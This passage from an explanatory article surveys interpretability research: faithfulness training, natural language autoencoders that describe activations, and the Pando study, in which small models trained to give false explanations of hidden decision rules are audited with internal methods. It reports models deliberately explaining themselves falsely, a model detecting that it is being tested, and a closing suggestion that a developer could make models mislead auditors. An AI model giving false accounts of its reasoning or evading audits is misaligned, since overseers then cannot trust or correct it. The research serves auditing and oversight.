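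Training a model to improve on one test often improved its scores on others. Training for a damage test also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training for the unlearning score improved the other scores in 47 of 55 cases, excluding one training run. Training for one of the four damage tests improved another in only 96 of 144 cases. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict because a model scores higher on one by changing its answer and on the other by keeping it.

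The gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. They may also reflect something other than faithfulness. Before training, one model picked the spa trip but gave reasoning that a spa might not improve health. After training, its reasoning included the fact that rest is healthy. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but it would fit whether or not the model used that fact. Sun and colleagues claim only that the scores overlap without being interchangeable, not that they are valid.

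### Describing another model's activations

Researchers can also train a language model to describe the internal activity of another. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a method of this kind called natural language autoencoders. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works. One adapted copy of the model receives an activation h, a list of numbers from one layer, and writes a short description in English. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

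FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. Suppose a model has only two internal states, one for planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and one for planning to rhyme with "mouse". If the copy of the model that writes the descriptions always swaps them, and the copy that reconstructs activations from the descriptions has learned the swap, every reconstruction will be perfect even though every description is false.

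Such a complete swap is unlikely in practice, because training starts from summaries of the text the model was reading and penalises descriptions that drift far from that style. But this mainly keeps the descriptions readable, and the score doesn't measure whether they are true.

Anthropic's researchers therefore used other methods to check their main findings. In the rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the model's activity from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's actual activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. This is much better evidence than a good reconstruction, because a swapped description would have predicted the wrong effect.

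Interventions can show that a state matters without showing what it means. Anthropic also used the method to detect whether a model believes that someone is testing it, and changing the relevant activity or making the prompts more realistic had the expected effects. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, so the experiments don't settle whether "belief" is the right word for the state.

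### When the model's explanation is false

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's words can examine its internals instead. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when this helps. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each rule used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain their real rule, some learned a false explanation based on entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

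A more capable language model played the auditor. It saw ten of the model's decisions, usually with the output of one additional method, and had to predict other decisions. The table gives the percentage it got right, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points:

| Information besides the ten decisions | Model explains truthfully | No trained explanation | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
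| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Input gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

A truthful explanation helped more than any internal method, and a false one was slightly worse than no explanation. Relevance patching (a relative of LRP) and input gradients helped in all three situations. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

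Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method's scores depend on. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the facts' scores under relevance patching, but almost none under the methods that didn't help. For example, scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into likely next words, depended mostly on which fact was being scored.

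The benefit for predicting decisions was modest. For models with false explanations, a simple program given only the ten decisions and the information that the rule was a decision tree got 78.5% right, almost the same as relevance patching. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts the rule used. On a measure that penalizes both missed facts and wrongly named ones, where 100 is perfect, it scored 75.6 for these models, compared with 70.7 for the program and 64.2 for the auditor with only the ten decisions.

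These were small models with short rules and clearly labelled facts, so the methods that failed here may do no better on harder audits. The success of gradients may not carry over either, because Zhong and colleagues trained some models to give false explanations in words but none to produce misleading gradients, as Heo and colleagues did with image classifiers. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could try to do both.
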